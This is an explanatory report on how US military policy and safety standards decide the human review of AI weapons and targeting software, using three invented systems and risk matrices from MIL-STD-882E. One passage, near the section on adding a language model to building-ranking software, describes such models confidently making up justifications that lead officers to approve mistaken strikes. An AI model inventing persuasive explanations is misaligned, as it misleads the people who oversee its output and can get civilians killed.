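# Human review of military AI: how the use case and its risks decide what people must check

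## What human review means and when it takes place

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons that find and attack targets, and in software that sorts satellite images and sensor reports and proposes targets to staff officers. Human review is any check that a responsible person makes of such a system before it enters service, or of its output before or while people act on it. In system review, engineers, testers, lawyers and officials examine a system before development or before fielding (making it available for operational use). In output review, a commander or operator examines a single recommendation or engagement during operations and lets it proceed or stops it.

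The United States has published its procedure in the most detail. The main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite by number as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012, and the January 2023 wording appears to be the latest in public view, although President Trump ordered an update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). (Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has also gone by the name Department of War.)

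### System review and output review

The following three systems are invented but resemble real ones. System A is a gun that defends a base against drones. System B is a munition that flies over an area searching for armoured vehicles. System C is software that ranks buildings as possible targets.

System review of any of the three can be slow because it follows a development programme's schedule rather than an enemy's. Testers can fly System B over decoys, in dust and near farm machinery, send it back to the engineers and fly it again. Lawyers can ask for more data and wait for it.

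During operations, reviewers do not control how much time they have. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and shows up on radar two kilometres from the base arrives in 40 seconds, and the operator of System A has to recognise a mistake and stop the gun within that time. A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a case in which officers have only seconds to authorise. An officer may have minutes or hours to check a building on System C's list, because it will not move, but the number of targets makes review difficult. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the AI model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average gives an idea of the workload, but not of the time available for each check,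 because staffs work in parallel and prepare many targets long in advance.

Reviewers' workload may well grow. Drawing on internal documents seen by Bloomberg, Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026, which opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that such targeting may move too fast for the people who have to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

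The two kinds of review also draw on different knowledge. Testing can show how often System C mistakes a warehouse for a barracks, which an officer looking at one building cannot work out. But the officer may have heard that a family moved into the building last week. NOTUS recounts that early in the Iran war US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labeled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Whatever part AI played in that strike, even a well-tested system can miss an outdated entry like this, and only someone who checks the particular target is likely to catch it.

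System B is a special case because nobody looks at the vehicle it finds before System B attacks. Output review therefore has to happen at launch, when a commander decides whether to send the system into a given area at a given time. Everything after launch depends on what system review established beforehand.

### Weapons and decision-support systems

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, Directive 3000.09 categorizes weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less by how sophisticated the weapons are. Target selection, which separates the categories, means identifying a particular target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

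A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still track the target, time the shot and steer the final approach. The usual example is the fire-and-forget missile. A pilot picks one aircraft, fires and turns away, and the missile homes in unaided.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. System B is an autonomous weapon. Its user chooses an area and a class of target, such as a model of tank. Under the Department of Defense definitions, a class does not count as a specific target group, though a particular formation of enemy tanks would. A fire sprinkler works in a similar way, responding to any sufficient heat, whether from a burning curtain or a blowtorch. Such weapons do not need recent AI. The Israeli Harpy drone circles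 for up to nine hours until it detects emissions that match its library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes it in his 2022 commentary *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one whose operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. System A, for example, is a gun that fires at incoming drones by itself, but a soldier watches from a console and can stop it.

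A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not release weapons itself. A navigation app does something similar when it lists three routes and leaves the choice to the driver. Military examples include System C and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's digital map and control platform. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that US forces use Maven in every combatant command.

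Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and most readers take that to exclude software like System C. In a letter to the defence secretary about the coming update, Senator Ruben Gallego asked separately about friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and recommendations by decision-support systems (Gallego, 2026). In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software which selects targets and directs munitions meets the directive's own test for an autonomous weapon, whether or not it is inside the munition. They propose a new definition that would still exclude System C as long as an officer picks the building. But they also write of covering any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include System C.

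The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon *can* do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people *intend* it to do. A drone that can choose targets, but whose operators have standing orders not to use that ability, therefore seems to fit both. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the Altius drone as an example. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as able to run a whole mission under supervision. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each engagement, so a reviewer who looked only at the hardware would put the drone in the wrong category.

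Events can also blur the boundary. In a scenario from the same article, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The drones now hunt for single tanks, and it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected.

### In, on and out of the loop

Journalists, scholars and many officers use different terms, which refer to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, chooses an action and carries it out. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites legal scholars who use the word interchangeably with "algorithmic decision-making". With a human *in* the loop, the system waits for a person to select or approve the target. With a human *on* the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human *out of* the loop, it acts without needing anyone's consent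 or supervision.

The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, but the match is rough. A fire-and-forget missile counts as "in the loop" although the pilot may be unable to call it back, while the operator of System A, who is only "on the loop", can stop the gun during an engagement. The phrases also don't indicate how carefully a person checks. An officer who approves a target is in the loop whether the decision takes two seconds or an hour.

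Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and it does not require a person to approve each engagement or steer the weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that the standard means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the setting.

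Officials nevertheless keep describing the policy as requiring a human in the loop. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS that an operator has "always been in the loop" whenever US forces use autonomous capabilities, and said the department upholds this through Directive 3000.09. But the directive defines weapons that need no operator input after activation and sets out a procedure for approving them. The same confusion appeared in 2021, when an army colonel quoted in Allen's commentary for CSIS said that policy obliged him to have a person authorise each engagement. The colonel worked on defences against drones, an area where the directive allows autonomy and exempts many systems from the extra approval by senior officials. In 2024, by contrast, the department's AI chief, Craig Martell, told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought it was possible to have a human in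 the loop for every autonomous decision.

The 2026 statement may describe practice rather than policy. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the department has not directly denied doing so. But practice can change while the policy text stays the same, and the Congressional Research Service says plainly that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. The official may also have meant only that a person always activates the weapon. In that sense, System B also has a human in the loop, so the phrase doesn't rule anything out.

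### What the law of armed conflict asks of people

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, applies to an attack whatever software the attacker uses. Australia's coalition partners word their policies differently, but The Cove finds that the same body of law underlies them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, is the fullest treaty statement of the rules on targeting. The United States has not ratified it but accepts distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding principles.

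Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. For System A, this largely means telling an enemy drone from a friendly or civilian aircraft. For System C, it means working out what people use a building for, which may not be visible from above.

Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for converting one into the other. Software may estimate how many people are in a building, but the advantage of destroying it depends on the commander's plan and can change within hours.

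Precautions are the steps that attackers must take where feasible: verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, giving warning when circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target proves to be civilian or the civilian harm would be excessive. Calling off an attack is difficult with System B, because the commander may learn nothing new after launch. One response, in the Department of Defense directive, is to require weapons to complete their engagements within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and otherwise to stop or request further input from the operator.

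These duties fall on people. The protocol places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the directive addresses the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. Unlike software, a commander can weigh an order, refuse an unlawful one and stand trial for obeying it. The official who spoke to NOTUS also placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command.

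That responsibility may be hard to enforce. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons are so opaque and unpredictable that it would be difficult to hold operators or developers to account. This objection is stronger when nobody could have foreseen the error than when testers had recorded a weakness and the commander knew of it. The written results of system review therefore matter after an accident as well as before one.

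The organisation also expects such weapons to struggle to tell civilians from combatants. But the US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. Neither claim seems likely to hold for every weapon. A gun that fires at drones above a perimeter fence and a munition that searches a road full of refugees pose different problems, even if they share much of their software.

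### The steps in order

The first five steps below make up system review, and the sixth is output review. People may return a system to an earlier step because of what they learn in the seventh. Not every system goes through every step. For example, the senior approval in Directive 3000.09 applies only to certain autonomous weapons, not to System C.

1. Describe the use: officials set down the mission, users, targets, environment, time limits and expected enemy countermeasures.
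2. Estimate the risk: analysts judge how likely a failure is in that use and how bad its consequences would be.
3. Place the human decision: designers and commanders settle which choices a person makes, and at what point.
4. Legal review and testing: lawyers assess whether forces can lawfully use the weapon, and testers try it under realistic conditions.
5. Senior approval: top officials approve or reject certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.
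6. Approval in operations: a commander or operator approves a strike, activates a weapon or stops an engagement.
7. Monitoring and investigation: the armed forces watch for changes in the system or its surroundings and look into errors.

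## Describing the use case

The same image detector, a program that finds chosen kinds of object in pictures, can sort a repair depot's maintenance photographs of trucks or pick out trucks in drone footage as possible targets. If it mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, the depot misfiles a photograph, but a targeting staff may kill the driver. The detector's error rate will also differ between the two uses, because mechanics photograph trucks from a few metres away in good light, while a drone films them from above, through haze, as the trucks' crews try to hide them.

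Someone who has examined only the model, the trained software, therefore can't say whether it is good enough. Review starts from the use case, the system's defined job. The AI Ethical Principles that the Department of Defense adopted in 2020 call for its AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testers to check safety, security and effectiveness within those uses. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, relies on the same idea when it defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", since nobody can measure reliability until those conditions are written down.

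### What a usable description states

A usable description of the use case covers the mission, the user, the decision that the system's output affects, the target set, the place and duration, the civilians likely to be present, the enemy's expected countermeasures, the data sources, and the fallback if the system fails.

The mission should be narrow enough for someone to tell afterwards whether the system accomplished it, such as "stop small drones from reaching the fuel store" rather than "improve base defence". The entry for the user gives a role and a level of training, because a specialist at a console will notice errors that a lieutenant with a tablet and other duties will miss. The decision affected is whatever people do differently because of the output. Developers can easily understate it, for example by saying that software only sorts a list when the order may determine which entries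 a busy officer never reaches.

A target set has to state what it excludes as well as what it includes, because "armoured vehicles" also covers armoured ambulances, vehicles whose crews are surrendering, and the army's own tanks. Place and duration matter because snow, darkness or a holiday weekend changes what the sensors detect and who is on the road. For civilians, an entry such as "farm workers at harvest, buses on the main road until 8 p.m." is more useful than "low" because testers can recreate those conditions and a commander can check for them before launch.

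The description should include countermeasures, because an enemy who learns how a detector recognises tanks will change how the tanks look or build cheap decoys. It should give the date as well as the name of each data source, since out-of-date data reportedly led to the strike on the girls' school in Iran. The fallback plan should state what the system does when it loses its data link, who takes over, and what equipment they use. A unit cannot rely on a manual method it no longer practises, even if its paperwork lists that method as the fallback.

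### Systems A, B and C

The entries in this table are illustrative and describe no real weapon or programme.

| | System A: base-defence gun | System B: searching munition | System C: building-ranking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Stop small attack drones from reaching an airbase | Destroy tanks of an advancing enemy brigade | Help staff find buildings that the enemy uses as command posts |
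| User | Air-defence soldier at a console | Artillery commander who orders the launch | Targeting officers at a headquarters |
| Decision affected | When to fire: the gun fires by itself, and the soldier can stop it | Where and when to launch: the munition then picks the vehicle | Which buildings officers examine first |
| Target set | Small uncrewed aircraft heading for the base; no crewed aircraft | Two named models of tank; no other vehicles | Command posts; no homes, schools, hospitals or places of worship |
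| Place and duration | Airspace within 2 km of the base; up to 12 hours per activation | A box of farmland 5 km by 5 km; 30 minutes | One city; each list expires after 24 hours |
| Civilians likely to be present | Traffic on a road outside the fence; occasional light aircraft | A few farm workers with tractors | Several hundred thousand residents |
| Expected countermeasures | Many drones at once, balloons as decoys, radar jamming | Dummy tanks, netting, jamming of satellite navigation | False radio traffic, moving staff into civilian buildings |
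| Data sources | Radar, cameras, the base's list of friendly flights | Onboard cameras, a library of vehicle images, a scouting report under an hour old | Satellite images, intercepted signals, a dated register of protected sites |
| Fallback | Gun stops; soldiers aim by hand and others take cover | Munition disarms itself and lands in an empty field | Analysts rank buildings by hand |

Each column describes a use rather than a product, so changing one entry can create a new use case even when the hardware stays the same. If the army moves System A to a civilian airport, the list of friendly flights may grow from a handful to hundreds a day, and an airliner missing from the list could be shot down. If a commander launches System B over a suburb, the area will contain delivery vans and school buses instead of a few tractors.

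Systems like A are also among those officials most want to hurry into service. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a November 2026 memo in which the defence secretary set out to reform the department's lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. A precise description at the start matters more when approval is quick, because officials have less time to discover that the developer and the base commander had different jobs in mind for the gun.

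### Questions for decision-support systems

Software has few physical limits like a gun's range or a munition's fuel supply, which restrict use regardless of what anyone writes down. System C, for example, will rank the buildings in any city once someone loads the data.

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers commanders a simplified framework for judging such software. The framework includes questions about scope, data, and how people and the machine work together.

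On scope, CSET asks whether users have and understand a clear definition of what the system is for. AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, so a version of System C trained on one city may do badly in another with different architecture. The report also separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a shell will land, but predicting where an enemy staff will move tomorrow is much harder because analysts lack accurate models of such choices and can't directly observe the reasons behind them. Some uncertainty will remain however much data the army collects. A careful description of System C would therefore limit it to evidence of how people use a building now, and exclude forecasts.

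One question is whether the training data support the system's conclusions. If reconnaissance drones fly mostly over the northern districts, System C may report more command posts there simply because it has more pictures of that area. Deception can also skew the data, and combat data are scarce. Analysts may have confirmed only a few dozen buildings in the whole collection as command posts. In that case, CSET advises that traditional intelligence work, with its richer understanding of context, can be more valuable.

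CSET also recommends treating the operator and the software as a single system with its own capabilities and limitations. The entry for users should therefore include their workload. An officer with two hundred buildings to check before the evening briefing has less time for each than an officer with ten, even if both have the same screen and training. Organisations also have biases. CSET warns of overreliance in extreme situations, when commanders will tolerate more risk.

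These questions have no set standard for an acceptable answer, and two careful staffs could answer them differently. They add to the description someone responsible for its limits during operations. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision-support system, and prepare those forces to change the software's settings as conditions change. Under that advice, an engineer might write "one city" in System C's description, and the commander might narrow it to four districts for the next two days.

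### How policy sorts uses into classes

Once officials have a description of the use, they can assign it to a class, which determines how much further checking it gets. Systems A and B fit existing classes in Directive 3000.09. System C is harder to classify, and the rules for software of its kind changed in 2026.

The earlier rules date from October 2024, when President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* covered AI in national security systems, the government's term for the computer systems used for its military, intelligence and classified work. The framework is no longer in force, but it remains a detailed public example of rules that sort AI by how it is used.

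The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. It also prohibited them from removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate casualties and collateral damage before a strike only if the AI had been rigorously tested within its "well-defined uses" and trained staff responsible for such estimates oversaw the work. The phrase "well-defined uses" is close to the wording of the 2020 principles.

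The framework counted a use as high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks, including to national security, human rights or safety. It presumed that certain activities were high-impact, such as using biometrics alone to identify individuals in real time for military action, or classifying a person as a suspected terrorist to inform decisions that could affect their safety or liberty. It left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

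Ranking buildings was not among the listed examples, but the general test would probably have covered System C if officers chose targets mainly from the top of its list. If engineers had later added an estimate of how many people were inside each building, the conditions on casualty estimates would also have applied.

For a high-impact use, an agency had to carry out minimum practices, several of which amount to writing and checking a use-case description. It had to:

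- state the intended purpose and expected benefit, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives;
- assess possible failure modes, and not use the AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks;
- judge whether the data fitted the purpose, asking the supplier for a description if it could not see the data itself;
- test the system in a realistic context and, where practicable, get an evaluation from an authority outside the development team;
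- train operators on the particular use, including its expected failures;
- hold periodic human reviews of changes in the context, risks and benefits.

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum contains no comparable framework. That is a fair description, since NSPM-11 has general requirements for testing, reliability and accountability but no list of prohibited or high-impact uses.

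The White House did, however, order a replacement, giving the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The committee's role appears in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which is mainly about cybersecurity. As of early December, the policy does not appear to be public. It may be late, or officials may have issued it without publishing it. Either way, outsiders can't tell which class, if any, System C would now fall into.

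The best public clue to the replacement is OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, which governs federal AI outside national security systems, because NSPM-11 requires the replacement to be as consistent with such civilian rules as is appropriate. According to *Accelerating Federal AI* (Jordan, 2025), M-25-21 also uses a "principal basis" test, under which a use is high-impact if an AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that can materially affect, for example, a person's rights or safety. The consultancy ML Strategies explains that agencies must test such AI and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. The Federation of American Scientists finds that M-25-21 has elements similar to the Biden-era guidance but is more flexible and leaves more to each agency.

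A civilian case from August 2026 shows that flexibility. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office advised that AI uses that support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category that needs more risk management. Whether software supports a decision or is its principal basis depends in practice on how people use it. For example, if recruiters read only the ten applications the software ranks highest, it has in effect rejected the rest.

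The same could happen with System C. According to its description, it affects the decision about which buildings officers examine first. During a quiet week they may examine all of them, so the ranking only saves time. During an offensive they may examine only the first twenty and pass those on for attack. The ranking may then be a principal basis for the strikes, although nobody has changed the software or the form. Officials who classify a use from its description alone will miss this, so somebody has to watch the users at work.

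### Where descriptions go wrong

Descriptions can also become outdated when a successful system is given new jobs. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how the Maven Smart System grew from a rather unsuccessful experiment by one army corps in 2020 to 20,000 active users by 2025. It argues that similar software should also be used to resupply artillery with ammunition and to plan air sorties. There is good reason to want this, since 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. But an error in a resupply plan can leave a battery short of shells, while an error in a target list can destroy the wrong building, so approval for one job is little evidence that the system is suitable for the other.

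Such growth may not require a new version or contract. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe software whose users can redesign workflows to suit their commander and connect new streams of data during operations. An officer might connect social media posts to System C, for example. No tester would have seen how it ranks buildings using those posts, and the enemy could write some of them. Certain changes to an autonomous weapon lead to a new senior review, but that procedure doesn't cover System C, and the 2024 framework, which included periodic reviews, is no longer in force. System C's own description would therefore need to specify which changes a user may make alone and which require new testing.

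If the description of System C said only that it "supports targeting", no test result could count as a failure, and almost any later use would seem to fit the description. Outsiders can seldom check how common such vague wording is. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* explains that the law exempts the department from the government-wide inventory of AI use cases, though the department committed to keeping an internal one.

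In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different Pentagon AI project. Four of them said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Requirements translate a described use into what engineers must build, so a mismatch there is hard to repair later. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The answers also don't show that vague purposes caused the mismatches. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which the director of the review distinguished from a binding department instruction.

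Large language models, which produce text in reply to written requests, are the hardest case because they have no fixed use. Office workers draft emails with Claude, and the same family of models reportedly helped to orchestrate strikes on Iran. NSM-25, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI policies as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), includes a prediction that "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability" might take over functions that individual tools had served. NSPM-11 goes further and directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff without delay. It also directs them to choose AI that is "optimized for their intended use". Agencies can follow both instructions only if someone specifies an intended use for each group of staff who get the model.

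The practical answer is to describe and approve each job separately. For example, "summarise maintenance logs for the repair depot" and "draft target nominations for an officer to check" can each have their own users, data and tests. Engineers can enforce part of this boundary by giving the depot's version no access to intelligence files, but enforcing all of it is hard because users can type any question into a text box and testers can try only a small share of them. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined use cases or guardrails can confuse operators and lead to misuse.

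Adding a language model can also change an existing use case in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose engineers add one to System C so that officers can ask why a building ranks third. The ranking stays the same, but the software now affects a second decision, whether to believe the list. Language models can present wrong information confidently and make up justifications, and CSET notes that they may make users more likely to accept a mistaken recommendation. An officer may approve the building because of a fluent explanation that has little to do with how System C ranked it. The description of the use case needs to include this second decision before testers can examine it.

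## Estimating the risk of a given use

Once officials have described a use, they can estimate its risk by combining the likelihood of a failure with the harm it would do. Over a year, System A might fire at birds dozens of times and never at a light aircraft, but the aircraft is the bigger worry because it carries people.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The department defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The definition expressly does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never engaging a target. Failures include human error, jamming, decoys and situations that nobody foresaw, as well as malfunctions and coding errors, so System B fails if it attacks a dummy tank, even if every component works.

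The directive does not define "acceptable" numerically. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, but none appear to be public. The directive refers developers to a general military standard for safety engineering.

### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

That standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, came out in 2012 and covers all kinds of hardware and software when a contract requires it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), traces the series back to 1969 and lists the current version as including Change 1, an amendment dated 27 September 2023. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but a successor, 882F, was then only a possibility.

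Under the standard, engineers list a system's hazards and work out what mishap each could cause. A mishap is an event that results in unintentional death, injury, or damage to equipment or the environment. The term clearly covers a gun that fires at a friendly helicopter. It fits less well when an officer orders a strike on an apartment block that System C has ranked as a command post, because the officer meant to hit that building. Change 1 helps a little by defining civilian harm and naming its mitigation among the requirements that developers may have to build in (Hales 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The action plan behind Change 1 gave examples of useful features, including a way to abort an attack after launch.

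Each hazard gets a severity category. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. It is Marginal if it could make someone miss at least one day of work, and Negligible if it is less severe than that.

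Engineers then choose a probability level, from Frequent (likely to happen often in the life of an item) to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. There is also a level called Eliminated for hazards that no longer exist. Severity and probability together give the risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
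| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Any failure that could kill someone belongs in the Catastrophic column, where even a chance of less than one in a million is rated Medium rather than Low. But the column does not distinguish one death from two hundred, so shooting down an airliner has the same severity as killing a tractor driver. Programmes may use a modified table if their service formally approves it, and a programme that puts a gun near an airport would have good reason to request one.

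The probability level also depends on whether engineers assess one munition or the whole inventory. Suppose each System B munition has a 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking a tractor. For a single munition, which flies once for 30 minutes, that might be Remote, which makes the risk Serious. But an army that uses 10,000 of them should expect about five such attacks. A mishap that "will occur several times" across an inventory is Occasional, so the risk is High. The standard describes every level for both a single item and an inventory, and requires programmes to write down the numerical definitions they use.

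For System A at a remote base, engineers might judge the probability of hitting a light aircraft to be Remote, which makes the risk Serious. System C's risk is harder to rate. It produces a new list every day, so it will almost certainly rank some homes too high, but how often people die as a result depends on the officers who check the list. Engineers must estimate how many mistakes those officers catch before they can assign a probability.

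The standard also ranks ways of reducing risk by effectiveness. For System A, the best option would be to remove the hazard by design, for example with a mechanical stop that prevents the gun from pointing at the flight path. If that is not feasible, engineers can change the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe, perhaps with shells that destroy themselves after a short distance. The next options are engineered features, such as a lock that holds fire when an aircraft sends a friendly signal, and then warning devices, such as a console alarm. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last.

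The list does not name output review, but review mostly consists of trained people following a procedure, which would put it in the last and weakest group of protections. An engineer who answers every concern about System C with "an officer will check" is relying on that group alone. The standard advises against doing so for hazards that could be Catastrophic or Critical. It also states that no amount of training or warning can move a hazard to Eliminated.

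### How autonomy raises the amount of work

The matrix works best for parts that wear out. Engineers can run many fuses until they fail and count the failures, but software doesn't wear out, and its failures depend on the conditions in which it runs. The Department of Defense acknowledges in the standard that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers therefore use the severity of a possible failure and the amount of control the software has to determine how thoroughly they must examine the software. The table shows how thorough that examination must be when a failure could kill.

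| Control category | What the software does | Required work if a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance of a planned, safe intervention | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | Same as category 1 |
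| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
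| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | None |

The safety standard and Directive 3000.09 define "semi-autonomous" differently. A fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous under the directive, but if nobody can call it back, its guidance software may belong in category 1 of the safety standard.

System B belongs in category 1 because nobody can intervene between its choice of a vehicle and the attack. Its developers must therefore analyse the code. This reveals less about a neural network, the kind of program behind most image recognition, than about older software, because the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training.

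System A moves between categories 1 and 2 because a soldier has time to stop the gun when one drone approaches, but perhaps not when thirty arrive together. If a failure could be lethal, the developer must do the same work in both categories, even with a soldier at the console.

Category 4 does not fit System C, although its developer might want it because the system controls no hardware. That category is for "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible mishaps, and a strike on the wrong building can kill people. Category 3 would fit if officers had several independent ways to catch a bad ranking, such as fresh images from another source and an up-to-date register of protected sites. If they see only what System C shows them, category 2 seems closer, and the developer would have to analyse the code too.

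This independence is easy to overestimate. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that software which ranks, frames and narrows information constrains the judgement of the person who receives it. An officer who opens the first ten files on System C's list decides freely on each one but does not choose which ten are at the top.

### Who may accept the risk

Someone must formally accept the remaining risk before the armed forces expose people to it. Under the standard, the department's acquisition instructions determine which official does this. They have long reserved decisions on High risks for a military service's top acquisition executive and decisions on Serious risks for a program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes. The programme manager may accept Medium and Low risks.

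An official can accept a Serious or High risk only after a representative of the future users, at the same level as the official, agrees. The procedure therefore represents the soldiers who will stand next to System A, but not the people who live near System C's targets.

Acceptance by rank prevents the manager who has to deliver a system on time from accepting its worst risks alone, but it also gives that manager a reason to prefer a lower estimate. With little data, engineers could honestly rate System B's attacks on tractors as either Occasional or Remote. The decision goes to the top acquisition executive if the rating is Occasional, but stays one level down if it is Remote.

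If developers skip any of the software analysis required for System B, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then faces a similar choice between paying for the missing work and preparing a formal assessment so that a more senior official can accept the High risk.

### The Pentagon's AI guide and the Army's layers

The Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* covers all AI, including office software. It is voluntary, and its questions are not meant as go/no-go criteria. Assessors look for social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks. They decide for themselves which consequences to call minor, modest, major or extreme, then place each risk in one of four probability bands.

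Each combination of probability and consequence has a score. In one of the guide's examples, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12. The team's precautions make the event very unlikely, which lowers the score to 4, the residual risk. Assessors add up the scores in each group of risks and compare the results with limits that the responsible officials have chosen. The guide's example limits are a score below 6 for every risk, a sum below 30 for every group, and zero risk of human or environmental harm. If a system exceeds its limits, the team should refer the decision to more senior fielding authorities.

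The bands are too wide for weapons. "Very unlikely" runs from 0 to about 20%, so a munition that killed a civilian in one of every ten flights would score 4, the same as one that did so once in a million flights. Both would stay within the limit of 6. The example's third limit would rule out the first munition, but also every other weapon, since none has zero risk of human harm. Adding scores is also a problem, because a team can change the total by splitting one risk into three or merging three into one.

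The guide is more useful for systems that depend on each other. In another example, one AI capability has a 30% influence on a second, so 30% of the first one's score counts towards the second one's total. System C relies on an image detector in a similar way. The percentage is a guess, but writing it down at least makes the team notice that a change to the detector can make System C riskier.

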